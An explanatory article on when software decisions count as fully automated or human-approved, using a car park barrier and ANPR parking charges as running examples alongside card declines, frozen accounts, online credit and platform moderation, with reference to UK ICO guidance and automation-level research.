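# Fully automated decisions: when software may grant or refuse without a human check

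## What makes a decision fully automated?

A fully automated decision is one about a person that takes effect before any human has assessed the case. Software makes such decisions when it opens a car park barrier, declines a card payment or switches off a driver's account. A human-approved decision takes effect only after a person with the power to change it has assessed the case. Engineers, researchers who study how people work with machines, and data protection regulators draw the line between the two in somewhat different places.

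A car arriving at a car park barrier illustrates the difference. A camera photographs the number plate. Software turns the picture into text (automatic number plate recognition, or ANPR, which the next section explains) and looks for that text on an allowlist, a list of plates the operator has agreed in advance to let in. What happens next depends on how the operator has set up the entrance. At an unattended barrier, the software raises the arm or leaves it down, and nobody looks at the car. At a push-button barrier, the software displays a recommendation, and the arm stays down until an attendant presses the button. At a watched barrier, the software raises the arm by itself, while an attendant watches the entrance on a screen and can stop the arm.

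These arrangements are usually called human "out of the loop" (unattended), "in the loop" (push-button) and "on the loop" (watched). The unattended barrier produces fully automated decisions, and the push-button barrier produces human-approved ones. The watched barrier is harder to classify because the attendant may or may not assess a given car. If she is looking at another screen when a car arrives, its admission is fully automated. If she studies the car before the arm rises, a human has assessed the case, although the arm would have risen without her. The design still belongs with the unattended barrier, because the arm does not wait for her.

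Another drawback of the loop phrases is that different fields use them differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the human has to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human has to authorise an action; and machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the system. "Out of the loop" also has a second sense in psychology, where it describes operators who have become passive and lost their grasp of what the machine is doing, which can happen even when they still have to approve its actions.

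### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known attempt to be more exact came from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale from full human control to full computer control. According to O'Reilly's later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version of the scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, and adds the barrier.

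| Level | What the computer does | At the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts | The attendant reads the plate, checks a paper list and lifts the arm |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A screen lists admit, refuse and send to visitor parking |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen drops the options that do not fit this car |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "admit", and the attendant lifts the arm |
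| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The arm rises when the attendant presses the button |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The arm rises after five seconds unless the attendant stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The arm rises and an entry appears on the attendant's screen |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The arm rises, and the attendant can look up the entry in a log |
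| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its program calls for it | The arm rises, and the attendant gets an alert for some cars |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The arm rises, and the attendant has no screen, log or control |

The push-button barrier is at level 5. The watched barrier is at level 6 if the arm pauses long enough for the attendant to stop it, and at level 7 if she learns of the car only as it drives in. An unattended barrier can be anywhere from level 7 to level 10, depending on what the operator can find out afterwards.

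A single number cannot fully describe how automated a job is, because a machine may do all of one part and none of another. The 2000 paper therefore divided the work into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. At the barrier, the camera gathers, the plate-reading software analyses, a person or a machine chooses whether to open, and a motor acts. The unattended and push-button barriers use the same camera, software and motor, and differ only at the choosing stage, so calling an entrance "automated" because of its equipment tells a driver almost nothing about who decides. The earlier stages do limit the later ones, however. An attendant who sees the words "not on the list" but no photograph of the plate makes the final choice but cannot tell if the software has misread a letter.

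Researchers have had less success predicting people's behavior with these models. Critics complained that the 1978 levels gave designers no guidance, though the textbook notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended them to. In a reply to Kaber's comments, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may not describe what operators in complex systems do. The levels and stages are safer for describing an entrance than for predicting how well its attendant will perform.

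### Who has to act for the decision to happen

The scale also obscures a change in the kind of role the human plays, as Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. It treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, but at level 5 a decision takes effect only if the human approves it, whereas at level 6 it takes effect unless the human stops it.

They use this causal difference to redefine the loop terms. A person is in the loop, or *constitutive*, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or *corrective*, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. A simple check is whether decisions continue when the attendant is away. At the push-button barrier the queue stops moving, so she was constitutive. At the watched barrier cars keep coming in, so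 she was corrective. Where she sits and how many screens she has do not affect the classification.

If a decision requires a signature, the person who signs is constitutive, however routine the signing has become. An attendant who watches a car closely and decides to let it through makes no causal difference to that admission. Baum and Laux allow that her watching still has value, because she would have stopped a faulty admission. When she does step in, she becomes necessary to that outcome, and for that driver the watched barrier works like the push-button one.

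Corrective roles also differ in when the correction comes:

- *Synchronous* correction happens before the decision takes effect, as when the attendant stops the arm.
- *Asynchronous* correction happens afterwards and changes later decisions, as when a manager reads the week's log on Friday and adjusts the software.
- *Anticipatory* correction happens in advance, as when the manager sets how certain the software must be of a plate before it opens, and revises the setting in the light of experience.

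Only synchronous correction can help the driver at the barrier now. Correction is synchronous if it can happen before a decision reaches anyone, however long that takes. Suppose the operator holds its parking charges in a queue for three days, during which a clerk may cancel any of them, and then sends out the rest automatically. The clerk's power is still synchronous, because he can use it before the charges go out.

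The term "fully automated" describes a particular decision, not a machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that prompts its driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver therefore has several roles at once. Similarly, a car park operator can leave admission to the software and still have a clerk approve every charge, so whether the car park is fully automated depends on which decision is meant.

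The causal account is the clearest of those on offer, but the push-button barrier exposes a weakness in it. While the attendant is at lunch, the process produces no output and so, under the definition, no decision. But the barrier stays shut, which amounts to a refusal for the driver waiting outside, and no human has assessed that either. Requiring approval guards against wrongful admission (letting in someone not entitled to enter) but does not by itself guard against wrongful refusal (turning away someone who is entitled).

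### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law requires more than a causal role for a person, since that role can be entirely formal. In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording is from *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the rule for police and other law-enforcement bodies in the Data Protection Act as amended in 2025. The general rule in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, matches it. The test matters for significant decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. A later section covers its consequences.

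The fullest account of "meaningful" comes from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
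- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the person to meet the listed criteria for every decision about an individual, with a record of how they took part. The push-button attendant could fail in several ways. She would have no discretion if she had orders never to overrule the screen. She might not know that the software confuses certain letters, or might see the recommendation without the photograph. In each case she would still be constitutive in Baum and Laux's sense.

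Human involvement is meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software raises customers' credit limits in real time based on a profile, with a human looking at a case only if the customer challenges the result. An appeal may correct a mistake, but the original decision still lacked meaningful human involvement.

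By the same reasoning, the ICO does not count design work as human involvement in individual admissions. People choose the cameras, write the software and set the thresholds long before the system assesses any particular person, so those choices cannot alter a specific outcome. Typing in the data for a system to decide on does not count either, nor does ad hoc spot-checking. If a supervisor looks at one charge in fifty, the other forty-nine have had no check. A good sampling programme may well improve the system, but the unsampled decisions are still fully automated.

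The ICO gives an example of a decision with enough human involvement not to count as fully automated. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a defined number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Although the software gathered the facts and raised the case, the manager made the decision. A parking operator could use the same arrangement, with cameras flagging an overstay and a clerk looking at the record before deciding whether to send a charge.

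All of this is still provisional. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

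### Judging a person or applying a rule

The ICO also asks whether the software has made a decision at all. Under its draft guidance, a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and a system that only applies a rule that a human has set is not making one. For example, if a business chooses in advance which payment cards it takes, the business has made the decision, even though a machine accepts or rejects each card. By contrast, a lettings platform's system makes a decision when it analyses a person's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", and then allows or blocks the lease based on its judgement of that person.

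An allowlist looks much more like the payment cards than the lettings platform, because the operator picked the plates and the software matches them. The unattended barrier is near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it is fully automated in the ordinary sense, since the arm moves before anyone has assessed the case. But the software may not be making a decision in the ICO's sense. The ICO's distinction depends on who made the decision, and for the simplest barriers that would be the person who wrote the list.

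### Where the lines blur

This answer is hard to reconcile with what the ICO says about design. On the ICO's view, a person who designs a system takes no part in its decisions, but on this answer, a person who sets the system's rule has made them. The difference between designing a system and setting its rule lies in how much the system still has to work out about the individual, which is a matter of degree. A barrier that refuses any plate with three unpaid charges applies a rule, but the rule is about payment behaviour, which the lettings platform also analyses. If the barrier also counts the driver's past overstays and gives each factor a weight, the rule has become a score, with no obvious point at which it changed. Even a plain allowlist depends on software that reads dirty plates correctly, and when a misreading leads to a refusal, nobody chose to refuse that driver.

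Charges raise the same difficulty with more at stake. "Bill every car that stays longer than two hours" is as simple a rule as the one about payment cards, but the ICO lists issuing a "penalty, fine, or charge" among the decisions with a legal effect. The draft guidance has no example that combines such a simple rule with a legal effect. The late-attendance case comes close because the employer also set a fixed number of occasions in advance, but a manager makes the decision, so the ICO did not need to say whose decision an automatic warning would have been.

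The line between fully automated and human-approved decisions also blurs because organisations describe their systems by the job title of the person at the end of the process, not by what that person does. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many of those recruiting with such tools were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had called their software decision support when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. Thirty conversations cannot give a rate for employers in general, and the ICO described the reliance only as "likely", but the conversations do show that an organisation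 can be sincerely wrong about which kind of decision it is making.

People who supervise AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) can develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue": after enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. An attendant on her four-hundredth car of the morning is in a similar position, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, also makes her less likely to check. Baum and Laux would still call her constitutive, because the arm won't move until she presses the button, but they add that someone who approves everything without judgement is not overseeing the system. In their view, a well-prepared person with a stop control can protect people better than an inattentive one with an approve button.

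An Australian rule depends much less on whether a decision is fully automated. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the country's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of computer programs to "make or inform" decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, Australia's information commissioner. The program must be substantially and directly related to the decision. *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), from the law firm Holding Redlich, explains that a program can meet this test when it is a key factor in a human's decision. If admission to a car park mattered enough to fall under the rule, the operator would have to disclose both the push-button barrier and the unattended one, regardless of whether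 the attendant had really looked.

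## How does a car park decide whom to admit and whom to charge?

A car park with number plate cameras can make two decisions about a driver: whether to let the car in, and whether to send a parking charge afterwards. For admission, the software usually reads the plate once and compares it with a list. At a site without a barrier, a charge depends on two readings, one at entry and one at exit, and on the inference that the car stayed there between them. That inference can be wrong even when both readings are correct.

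### From image to text

Suppose a car with the plate AB12 CDE turns into the entrance. A sensor in the road, or software that monitors the video feed, detects it and triggers the camera. According to the ICO's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition (ANPR)*, ANPR systems generally capture an overview image of the vehicle, a close-up of the plate and the registration as text. They commonly add the date, time and location.

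To turn the image into text, the software locates the plate, crops the picture to it, straightens the result and then reads the characters. It straightens the picture because a camera above or beside the lane photographs the plate at an angle. The most effective setup in *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion* (2026), a comparison of plate-reading models, used a separate program for each job. Many of the plates were tilted and would have been harder to read without straightening.

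Plate-reading software typically attaches a confidence score to its result, and the operator or its supplier chooses how high the score must be before the system acts. If the threshold is 0.9 and the software reads AB12 CDE with a score of 0.98, the system passes the text to the next step. If mud covers the last letter and the score falls to 0.6, the system can take another picture, refer the car to a person or treat the plate as unread. A higher threshold stops the system from acting on some misreads, but more drivers have to wait for help. The score reflects how well the image fits a set of characters, so a false plate with clear lettering will score as well as a genuine one.

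### Opening a barrier

At a staff car park, the barrier rises if the car's number plate is on the allowlist. If it isn't listed, the driver can press an intercom button. The operator can also set the software to accept a near match, such as a plate that differs from a listed one by a single character. This reduces wrongful refusals but will occasionally admit a stranger with a similar plate.

Public car parks with barriers often let any car in, then use software at the exit to check for a payment against its number plate. If the software misreads the plate, the barrier stays down for a driver who has already paid.

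In either arrangement, a person assesses the car only if something goes wrong. If the score is too low, the software may refer the car to an attendant, who can look at the plate on a screen and raise the arm. If the score is high but the software is wrong, the driver has to ask for help, and the attendant then corrects a refusal that took effect a minute or so earlier without human review.

### Charging without a barrier

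Now suppose the same car visits a supermarket with two hours' free parking and no barrier, so the software does not have to decide whether to admit it. The entrance camera records AB12 CDE at 10:04 and the exit camera records it at 12:31. The software pairs the two readings, calculates a stay of two hours and 27 minutes, and flags an overstay. At a site where drivers pay, it also searches the payment records for the plate. To send the charge by post, the operator gets the keeper's name and address from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA).

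The cameras measure how long the car was on the site, which includes time spent queuing or looking for a space. The *Private Parking Code of Practice* (2022), from DLUHC, the department then responsible for local government, distinguished that from the time the car was parked. A car that the cameras record as staying a few minutes over the limit may therefore have been parked for no longer than the limit allows.

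A person is supposed to check each case after the software flags it and before the operator sends a letter. The 2022 code, which the government withdrew later that year, barred operators from basing a charge on ANPR images without "a manual quality control check". The industry's own code has the same rule, which a driver quotes in *Wrongly issued ticket*, a thread on a motoring forum. Parkingeye describes its own check as detailed, manual and multi-step in *How is parking management regulated?*. A new government draft, also called *Private Parking Code of Practice* (2026), went before Parliament on 20 October 2026.

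A human-approved decision requires a clerk to assess each flagged stay, but it is hard to tell from outside whether this happens, and the volume of charges is large. Members of one trade body issued 9,173,081 charges in 2022, 90.64% of them from ANPR, according to the British Parking Association's *Private Parking*. The total for the whole private sector reached just under 14.5 million in 2024/25, according to RAC research that Auto Express reported.

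### Misread and misplaced readings

Some characters look alike, such as the letter O and the digit 0. Software can often tell those two apart by position, because current British plates have two letters, two digits and then three letters. Position does not help with E and F, and many personalised plates do not follow the pattern. Some drivers create the confusion deliberately. A screw between two 1s can make them look like an H, according to a report by the surveillance camera commissioner that Computer Weekly covered.

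Dirt, blur and low resolution can also leave too little detail in the picture to tell one character from another. When one car follows another closely, which parking operators call tailgating, the car in front can hide the plate of the car behind altogether. In its code, DLUHC suggested that a clerk who kept finding such cases might conclude the camera needed to move.

The effect of a misread depends on the site. At an allowlist barrier, it usually means a wrongful refusal. At the supermarket, if the exit camera reads AB12 CDF, the software has an entry for one plate and an exit for another. It cannot pair them, so it probably issues no charge, even if the driver overstayed. A misread is more serious where drivers pay. If both cameras make the same mistake, the software finds a complete visit by AB12 CDF and no payment for it. The charge then goes to the keeper of AB12 CDF, who may never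 have been near the site.

The consumer group Which? explained in a 2026 investigation of ANPR errors that badly sited cameras also cause misreads, particularly if they are high up or angled downwards. Such cameras can also accurately read the plates of cars that never parked. In 2024 John, a Which? member from Gloucestershire, rented a holiday cottage near Swanage on a narrow access road that passed a car park. The car park's operator issued four charges against him, which it removed after he complained. He concluded from Google Street View that the car park's camera had recorded him driving past. Under the ICO's checklist, organisations should place cameras so that they do not accidentally capture vehicles of no interest, and a camera facing a shared road does not meet that standard even if it reads plates accurately.

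### Correct readings, wrong conclusions

A cloned plate copies another vehicle's registration, so the software reads it correctly but the charge goes to the wrong person. Eric Lytra received nine charges from Horizon Parking between March and October 2025, all for overstaying at a Tesco car park, because another driver had used black tape to turn an L into an E to match his registration. He appealed and told the police, the DVLA and his insurer, but the charges stopped only after the police contacted the other driver. Horizon told Which? that altered or cloned plates can be hard to identify from images alone, and that it drops a charge when it finds credible evidence of cloning.

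A clerk can sometimes spot a cloned number plate by comparing the photograph of the car with the make, model and colour on the DVLA's record. DLUHC's code recommended this check for mistyped registrations. It would not catch a clone if the plate was copied from a similar car.

Which? tried to measure how common cloning is by sending freedom of information requests to the councils that issue the most parking fines. Five replied. Hackney cancelled 5,082 fines in 2025 because of cloned plates, Islington 2,756 and Haringey 2,581. Cancellations were up on 2023 by 147% in Manchester, 122% in Cardiff and 45% in Islington. In London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, where drivers of more polluting vehicles pay a daily charge, Transport for London cancelled 9,081 fines for the same reason. These figures count successful challenges, so they leave out anyone who paid a fine incurred by a clone or failed to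 prove the cloning. The council totals may also include tickets that wardens issued in the street without ANPR.

Other drivers try to make their plates unreadable with reflective tape or "stealth" plates. Jervis, in *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic*, reported in September 2026 that as many as one car in 15 is thought to have a plate that defeats the cameras. The same estimate was circulating in 2023, so it may not reflect any new measurement. Unlike a cloned plate, which costs another motorist money, an unreadable plate mostly costs the operator.

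Drivers can mistype their registration at sites where they enter it when they pay. In POPLA's *Keying error [Scenario 1]*, a case summary from an independent appeals service, cameras recorded a car entering and leaving, and the driver produced evidence of payment. The operator issued a charge because its list showed no payment for that plate. The software had compared the two records correctly, but the payment record contained a typing error. According to POPLA's *Keying error [Scenario 2]*, the operator should catch minor errors, such as one wrong digit, before it issues a charge, but need not catch major ones, such as an entirely different registration.

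Drivers do sometimes make major errors. In a case that Which? covered in 2021, a driver at Fistral Beach had entered every character of a registration wrong. JustPark, a parking app, said at the time that about 3% of its complaints about parking charges involved incorrect plate details. A payment machine connected to the entrance camera can prevent many of these errors by rejecting any registration that does not match a car on the site, as DLUHC's code proposed. The 2026 draft treats a mistyped registration as a minor error, and the new rules include reduced charges for genuine mistakes, according to *New Private Parking Code Set to End ‘Rip-Off’ Charges* (Salisbury, 2026).

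An allowlist can also be out of date. If an employee buys a new car on Saturday and the office updates the list on Wednesday, the barrier refuses her on Monday and Tuesday, and she complains. If the office forgets to remove a former employee, the barrier keeps admitting him, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. The ICO tells organisations to keep the databases they match plates against accurate and up to date.

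### Double dipping

The parking trade calls it "double dipping" when software treats two short visits as one long stay. James Aitchison, a researcher at Which?, was charged this way twice within three months after dropping his partner at a railway station on consecutive days. The table shows how this can happen, using invented times.

| What the car did | What the cameras recorded |
|---|---|
| Entered at 08:05 on Monday | Entry at 08:05 on Monday |
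| Left at 08:09 on Monday | Nothing |
| Entered at 08:04 on Tuesday | Nothing |
| Left at 08:10 on Tuesday | Exit at 08:10 on Tuesday |

The car spent ten minutes on the site, but the software calculates a stay of 24 hours and five minutes. The readings could be missing because a car in front hid the plate, a misread attached the exit to another registration, or a camera was out of action. In Which?'s podcast about the investigation, *The big ANPR glitch and why license plate cameras get it wrong*, Hannah Downes gives the example of a camera that reboots and misses every car that leaves in the meantime.

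The error is hard to spot only when both middle readings are missing, because the remaining entry and exit then look like an ordinary overstay. If the cameras had missed only Monday's exit, the record would show two entries followed by one exit. Software or a clerk could notice the error, since a car cannot enter twice without leaving.

This limits what the manual check can achieve. DLUHC's code called the check "particularly important" for detecting double dipping. But the two photographs are genuine, legible and correctly timed, so a clerk who only compares them with the text will approve the charge. To find the mistake, she would have to search for other traces of the car, such as a partial reading of a similar plate on Monday morning or a history of brief daily visits. The driver in the forum thread said they visited a site at 09:53 and again at about 20:05, and were charged for one continuous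 stay. If that is right, the operator either skipped the check or didn't search far enough to find the gap between the visits.

### What does 97% accuracy measure?

Which? cites an estimate that ANPR is about 97% accurate, which it converts into more than two million inaccurate readings a day. The estimate comes from the *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023) by Fraser Sampson, the outgoing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. He was describing the national ANPR system, whose cameras covered about 15,400 traffic lanes and submitted 75 to 80 million readings a day. "Even at an accuracy rate of 97%", he wrote, the system would produce up to 2.4 million misreads daily. He did not cite a test, and his phrasing suggests that he assumed the figure for the sake of the calculation.

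The 3% figure also predates the letter. Police Professional's *Police must rebut ‘lack of rigour’ claims in ANPR accuracy testing* (2018) reported up to 1.2 million misreads a day, or 3% of the total, which implies about 40 million readings a day. The volume had roughly doubled by 2023 while the error rate stayed at 3%, so officials seem to have carried the figure forward. In the report that Computer Weekly covered, the commissioner complained that misreads and missed reads on the police database "are not quantified".

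At best, 97% is the share of readings on public roads that match the plate in front of the camera. It is not the share of parking charges that are correct, although the podcast presents it as a rate of which "the industry boasts". It excludes cars that the camera failed to record, and those failures cause most double dipping. A cloned plate that the software reads correctly still counts as a success. Accuracy in a car park might be higher, since cars arrive slowly and one at a time, or lower if the installer put the camera in the wrong place.

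Some older figures come from road tolls. BGR's *How Often Are Toll Cameras Wrong?* cites a Washington State study that put plate reading in real-world use at "greater than 95% accuracy" as of 2024. Florida reversed 194,000 toll tickets because of misread plates in 2015 and 2016, and New York's toll cameras misread more than 3,600 plates in 2016. Inex, which makes such cameras, claims a false-positive rate below 0.05%. Both this and the Washington figure could be right, because a system that sets aside doubtful plates can have few false positives and still fail to read many plates.

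Number plate recognition software has performed well in recent academic tests, but these used collections of images, not working car parks. *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition* tested its models, without adjusting them, on four public datasets that were not used in training, and recognition rates stayed high. This is harder than the usual test, in which the training and test images come from the same collection. *LPLCv2* (2026) notes very high scores on most public benchmarks, but argues that existing datasets leave out common problems such as severe blur, and that even the best methods therefore remain of limited practical use in many real deployments. To address this, it introduces a dataset that grades plates by how hard they are to read. Neither study gives an error rate for a British car park, where how the camera is mounted may matter as much as the choice of model.

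### Two illustrations

In the absence of a measured rate, some arithmetic shows how errors in reading could turn into errors in charging. The inputs are assumptions.

Suppose each plate reading is correct 97% of the time, and errors at the entrance and exit are independent. Both readings are correct in 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of visits, so about 59 in every 1,000 visits contain at least one bad reading, compared with 30 if the site read each plate only once.

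Errors at the two cameras are unlikely to be independent, because mud that obscures a plate on the way in will probably still be there on the way out. If the same cars caused every error at both cameras, the share of visits with a bad reading would fall to 3%, but each of those visits would have two bad readings, which can send a charge to a stranger. Faults also cluster by site. If cameras missed 3% of cars at random, both of the middle readings in a double dip would go missing about once in 1,100 pairs of visits. Somebody who made the same drop-off every working day would wait more than four years for one such error, and James had two in three months. A persistent fault at the station seems more likely than bad luck, although some drivers among millions will be that unlucky.

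Most of the 59 visits would not lead to a wrongful charge, so the 5.9% is not a rate of wrongful charging. A single misread usually leaves the software without a matching plate reading to pair. The British Parking Association says 99.7% of parking events at its members' ANPR car parks end without a charge, which leaves about three charges per 1,000 visits, counting both correct and wrongful ones.

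Suppose that 20 of 1,000 visits are real overstays and the system catches all of them. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 980 visits, or 4.9. If the operator sends a charge for every flag, 4.9 of the 24.9 charges are wrong. That is about one in five (19.7%), even though the system treats 99.5% of compliant drivers correctly.

This is because compliant drivers vastly outnumber those who overstay, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful charges compared with the number of real overstays. If only five visits in 1,000 were real overstays, the same 0.5% error rate would produce almost exactly as many wrongful charges as rightful ones. As better enforcement teaches more drivers to keep to the limit, a larger share of the remaining charges would be mistaken unless the error rate also fell.

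The trade body's figure suggests that 25 charges per 1,000 visits is far too many for a typical site. But at three charges per 1,000 visits, one in five would still be wrong if the system, including any manual check, wrongly charged six compliant drivers in every 10,000. The 99.7% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 0.3% deserved their charge.

Appeal figures don't show how many charges were issued wrongly either. In 2022, drivers appealed 21% of the association's charges to the operator and won 53% of those appeals, so operators cancelled about 11% of all charges at that stage. Some of the drivers who won had broken the rules but had mitigating circumstances, and some drivers who had done nothing wrong will have paid without appealing.

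### When the mistake comes to light

If a barrier wrongly refuses a car, the driver knows within seconds, and the operator soon finds out because a queue builds up. The car, the plate and the driver are all at the entrance, so an attendant can settle the matter by looking. A wrongful admission is much less likely to be noticed, because a driver who gets in by mistake has no reason to report it.

A charge sent by post gives the driver no such warning. At a site without a barrier, the driver can leave without learning that the camera has missed the car's exit. The software pairs the readings later, a clerk may check them, the operator applies for the keeper's details, and a letter arrives days or weeks after the visit. The keeper then has to work out what happened on an ordinary day. James used train ticket stubs and Google location data from his phone to show that he had not stayed overnight,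 and both his charges were cancelled. Another driver sent screenshots of WhatsApp messages to a partner as evidence. Which? objects that this puts the burden of proof on the motorist, who has no access to the camera's records.

The delay lets the same fault produce more charges before anyone investigates. John learned of his four charges from 2024 only in January 2026, when he went to the operator's website to pay a different charge that he accepted as fair. He then looked up his son, who had stayed at the same cottage, and found even more charges against the son's car. His son had received no notice of them either.

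## What else does software decide with nobody checking?

Software declines card payments, freezes bank accounts, refuses credit, takes down posts and opens passport gates, often before any person has assessed the case. These decisions differ from parking decisions in how much harm a mistake does and how long the organisation could take to decide. A parking operator has days for a clerk to check a charge, while a bank has seconds to approve a card payment. An online lender could take days over a loan but often answers at once.

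### Card payments

When a customer pays by card, the shop's payment processor sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it within seconds, according to the trade outlet FF News. On Visa's network, software first scores the payment for fraud. One scoring system's inputs include the amount, the time of day and whether the account has a history at that shop, according to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*. The score runs from 1 (least risky) to 99 (most risky), and the bank decides how to use it.

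The bank's part is usually automatic too. Suppose its software declines any payment that scores 90 or more. A customer on holiday tries to buy an expensive camera late at night in a shop she has never visited. The payment scores 93, and the software declines it without anyone at Visa or the bank looking at it. A threshold of 95 would have let her payment through, but it would also let through more fraudulent ones.

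Scoring takes almost no time. In Axios' *Minute by minute*, an article that Visa paid for, Visa says that one of its related tools, which looks for criminals testing stolen or guessed card numbers, takes 20 milliseconds. Visa also claims that the tool cuts false declines by 85%.

Card payments are often declined. Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025) reports an overall approval rate below 87% in the United States, the lowest of any region. The declines include payments that failed for lack of money as well as suspected fraud, so the figure doesn't show how many were declined for fraud, or how many of those were mistakes. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) estimates that false declines cost the industry $213 billion worldwide in 2025. The consultancy's estimate does not include the number of people affected.

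A bank employee generally sees a mistaken decline only if the cardholder contacts the bank. Datos Insights notes that cardholders don't always call and that many use another card instead, so the bank may never learn of its mistake. Those who have another card face only a few awkward moments, but a driver with an empty tank and no other card may be unable to buy fuel. The ICO makes the general point that similar decisions, made at scale, can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all.

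### Frozen bank accounts

A frozen account can stop the rent, the food shopping and every other payment at once, whereas a declined payment stops only one purchase. Monitoring software typically compares the money going in and out with the customer's usual activity and with known patterns of fraud. Suppose a customer who normally receives only a salary gets £15,000 from a stranger and sends most of it on within the hour. Criminals move stolen money through other people's accounts this way, but someone who has just sold a car and paid off a loan produces the same pattern.

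The software cannot determine which it is, but it can freeze the account while some of the money is still there. An analyst may then review the alert and ask the customer for documents. A freeze that takes effect before this review is fully automated, even if the review starts only ten minutes later. At another bank, the software might only raise the alert, and an analyst would impose the freeze. A count of frozen accounts would not show how many the software froze by itself.

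The ICO uses an automated freeze on a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant, because it affects a person's finances and may have knock-on effects. The bank can lift the freeze in moments, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment or lost a house purchase. Customers often discover the freeze when a payment fails. They may not learn the reason, because UK law can prevent a bank from telling a customer that it has reported suspected money laundering.

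### Online credit

A lender's software typically uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely she is to repay, then approves or refuses the loan. The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions whose effect is as significant as a legal effect.

Upstart (2026), an American company whose software assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 558,014 loans in the second quarter of 2026 and classed 91% of its loans as fully automated. The number of loans had grown by 50% in a year, while the automated share had fallen by only one percentage point. For personal loans, "fully automated" covers the whole process from the first rate request to the payout. For car loans and credit secured on a home, it covers the process only up to approval, partly because some places require a person to act before the lender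 pays out. The measure also excludes any work that staff at the partner banks may do.

These figures cover only loans that were made, so they leave out refusals. Upstart's conversion rate was 19.7%, so about four in five rate requests did not lead to a loan. That group includes people the software turned down and people who saw the offer and declined it.

A refused applicant can try another lender, but an error in her credit record may lead that lender to refuse her too. If the first refusal was a mistake, the lender is unlikely to find out unless she complains. It can see which borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. At a car park barrier, by contrast, wrongful admissions go unnoticed.

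### Posts and accounts

Platforms use software to compare posts with material they have already banned, or to estimate whether a new post breaks their rules. The software may then hide the post, remove it or suspend the account. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains that, under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts someone's content must tell them and give its reasons. Platforms also send these reasons to a public database.

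On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. It classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated, which is about 1.6 billion, or nine million a day.

Most of them probably had little to do with free speech. According to Maynard's personal blog post *DSA statements of reasons*, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of all statements, and almost all of its statements concern product listings that the marketplace does not accept. The 43% therefore depends heavily on how one company handles its listings and would be a poor guide to what happens on a social network.

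A person may become involved when a user appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act began to apply, and that the platforms have reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with parking appeals, neither percentage is an error rate, and both may include decisions that people made.

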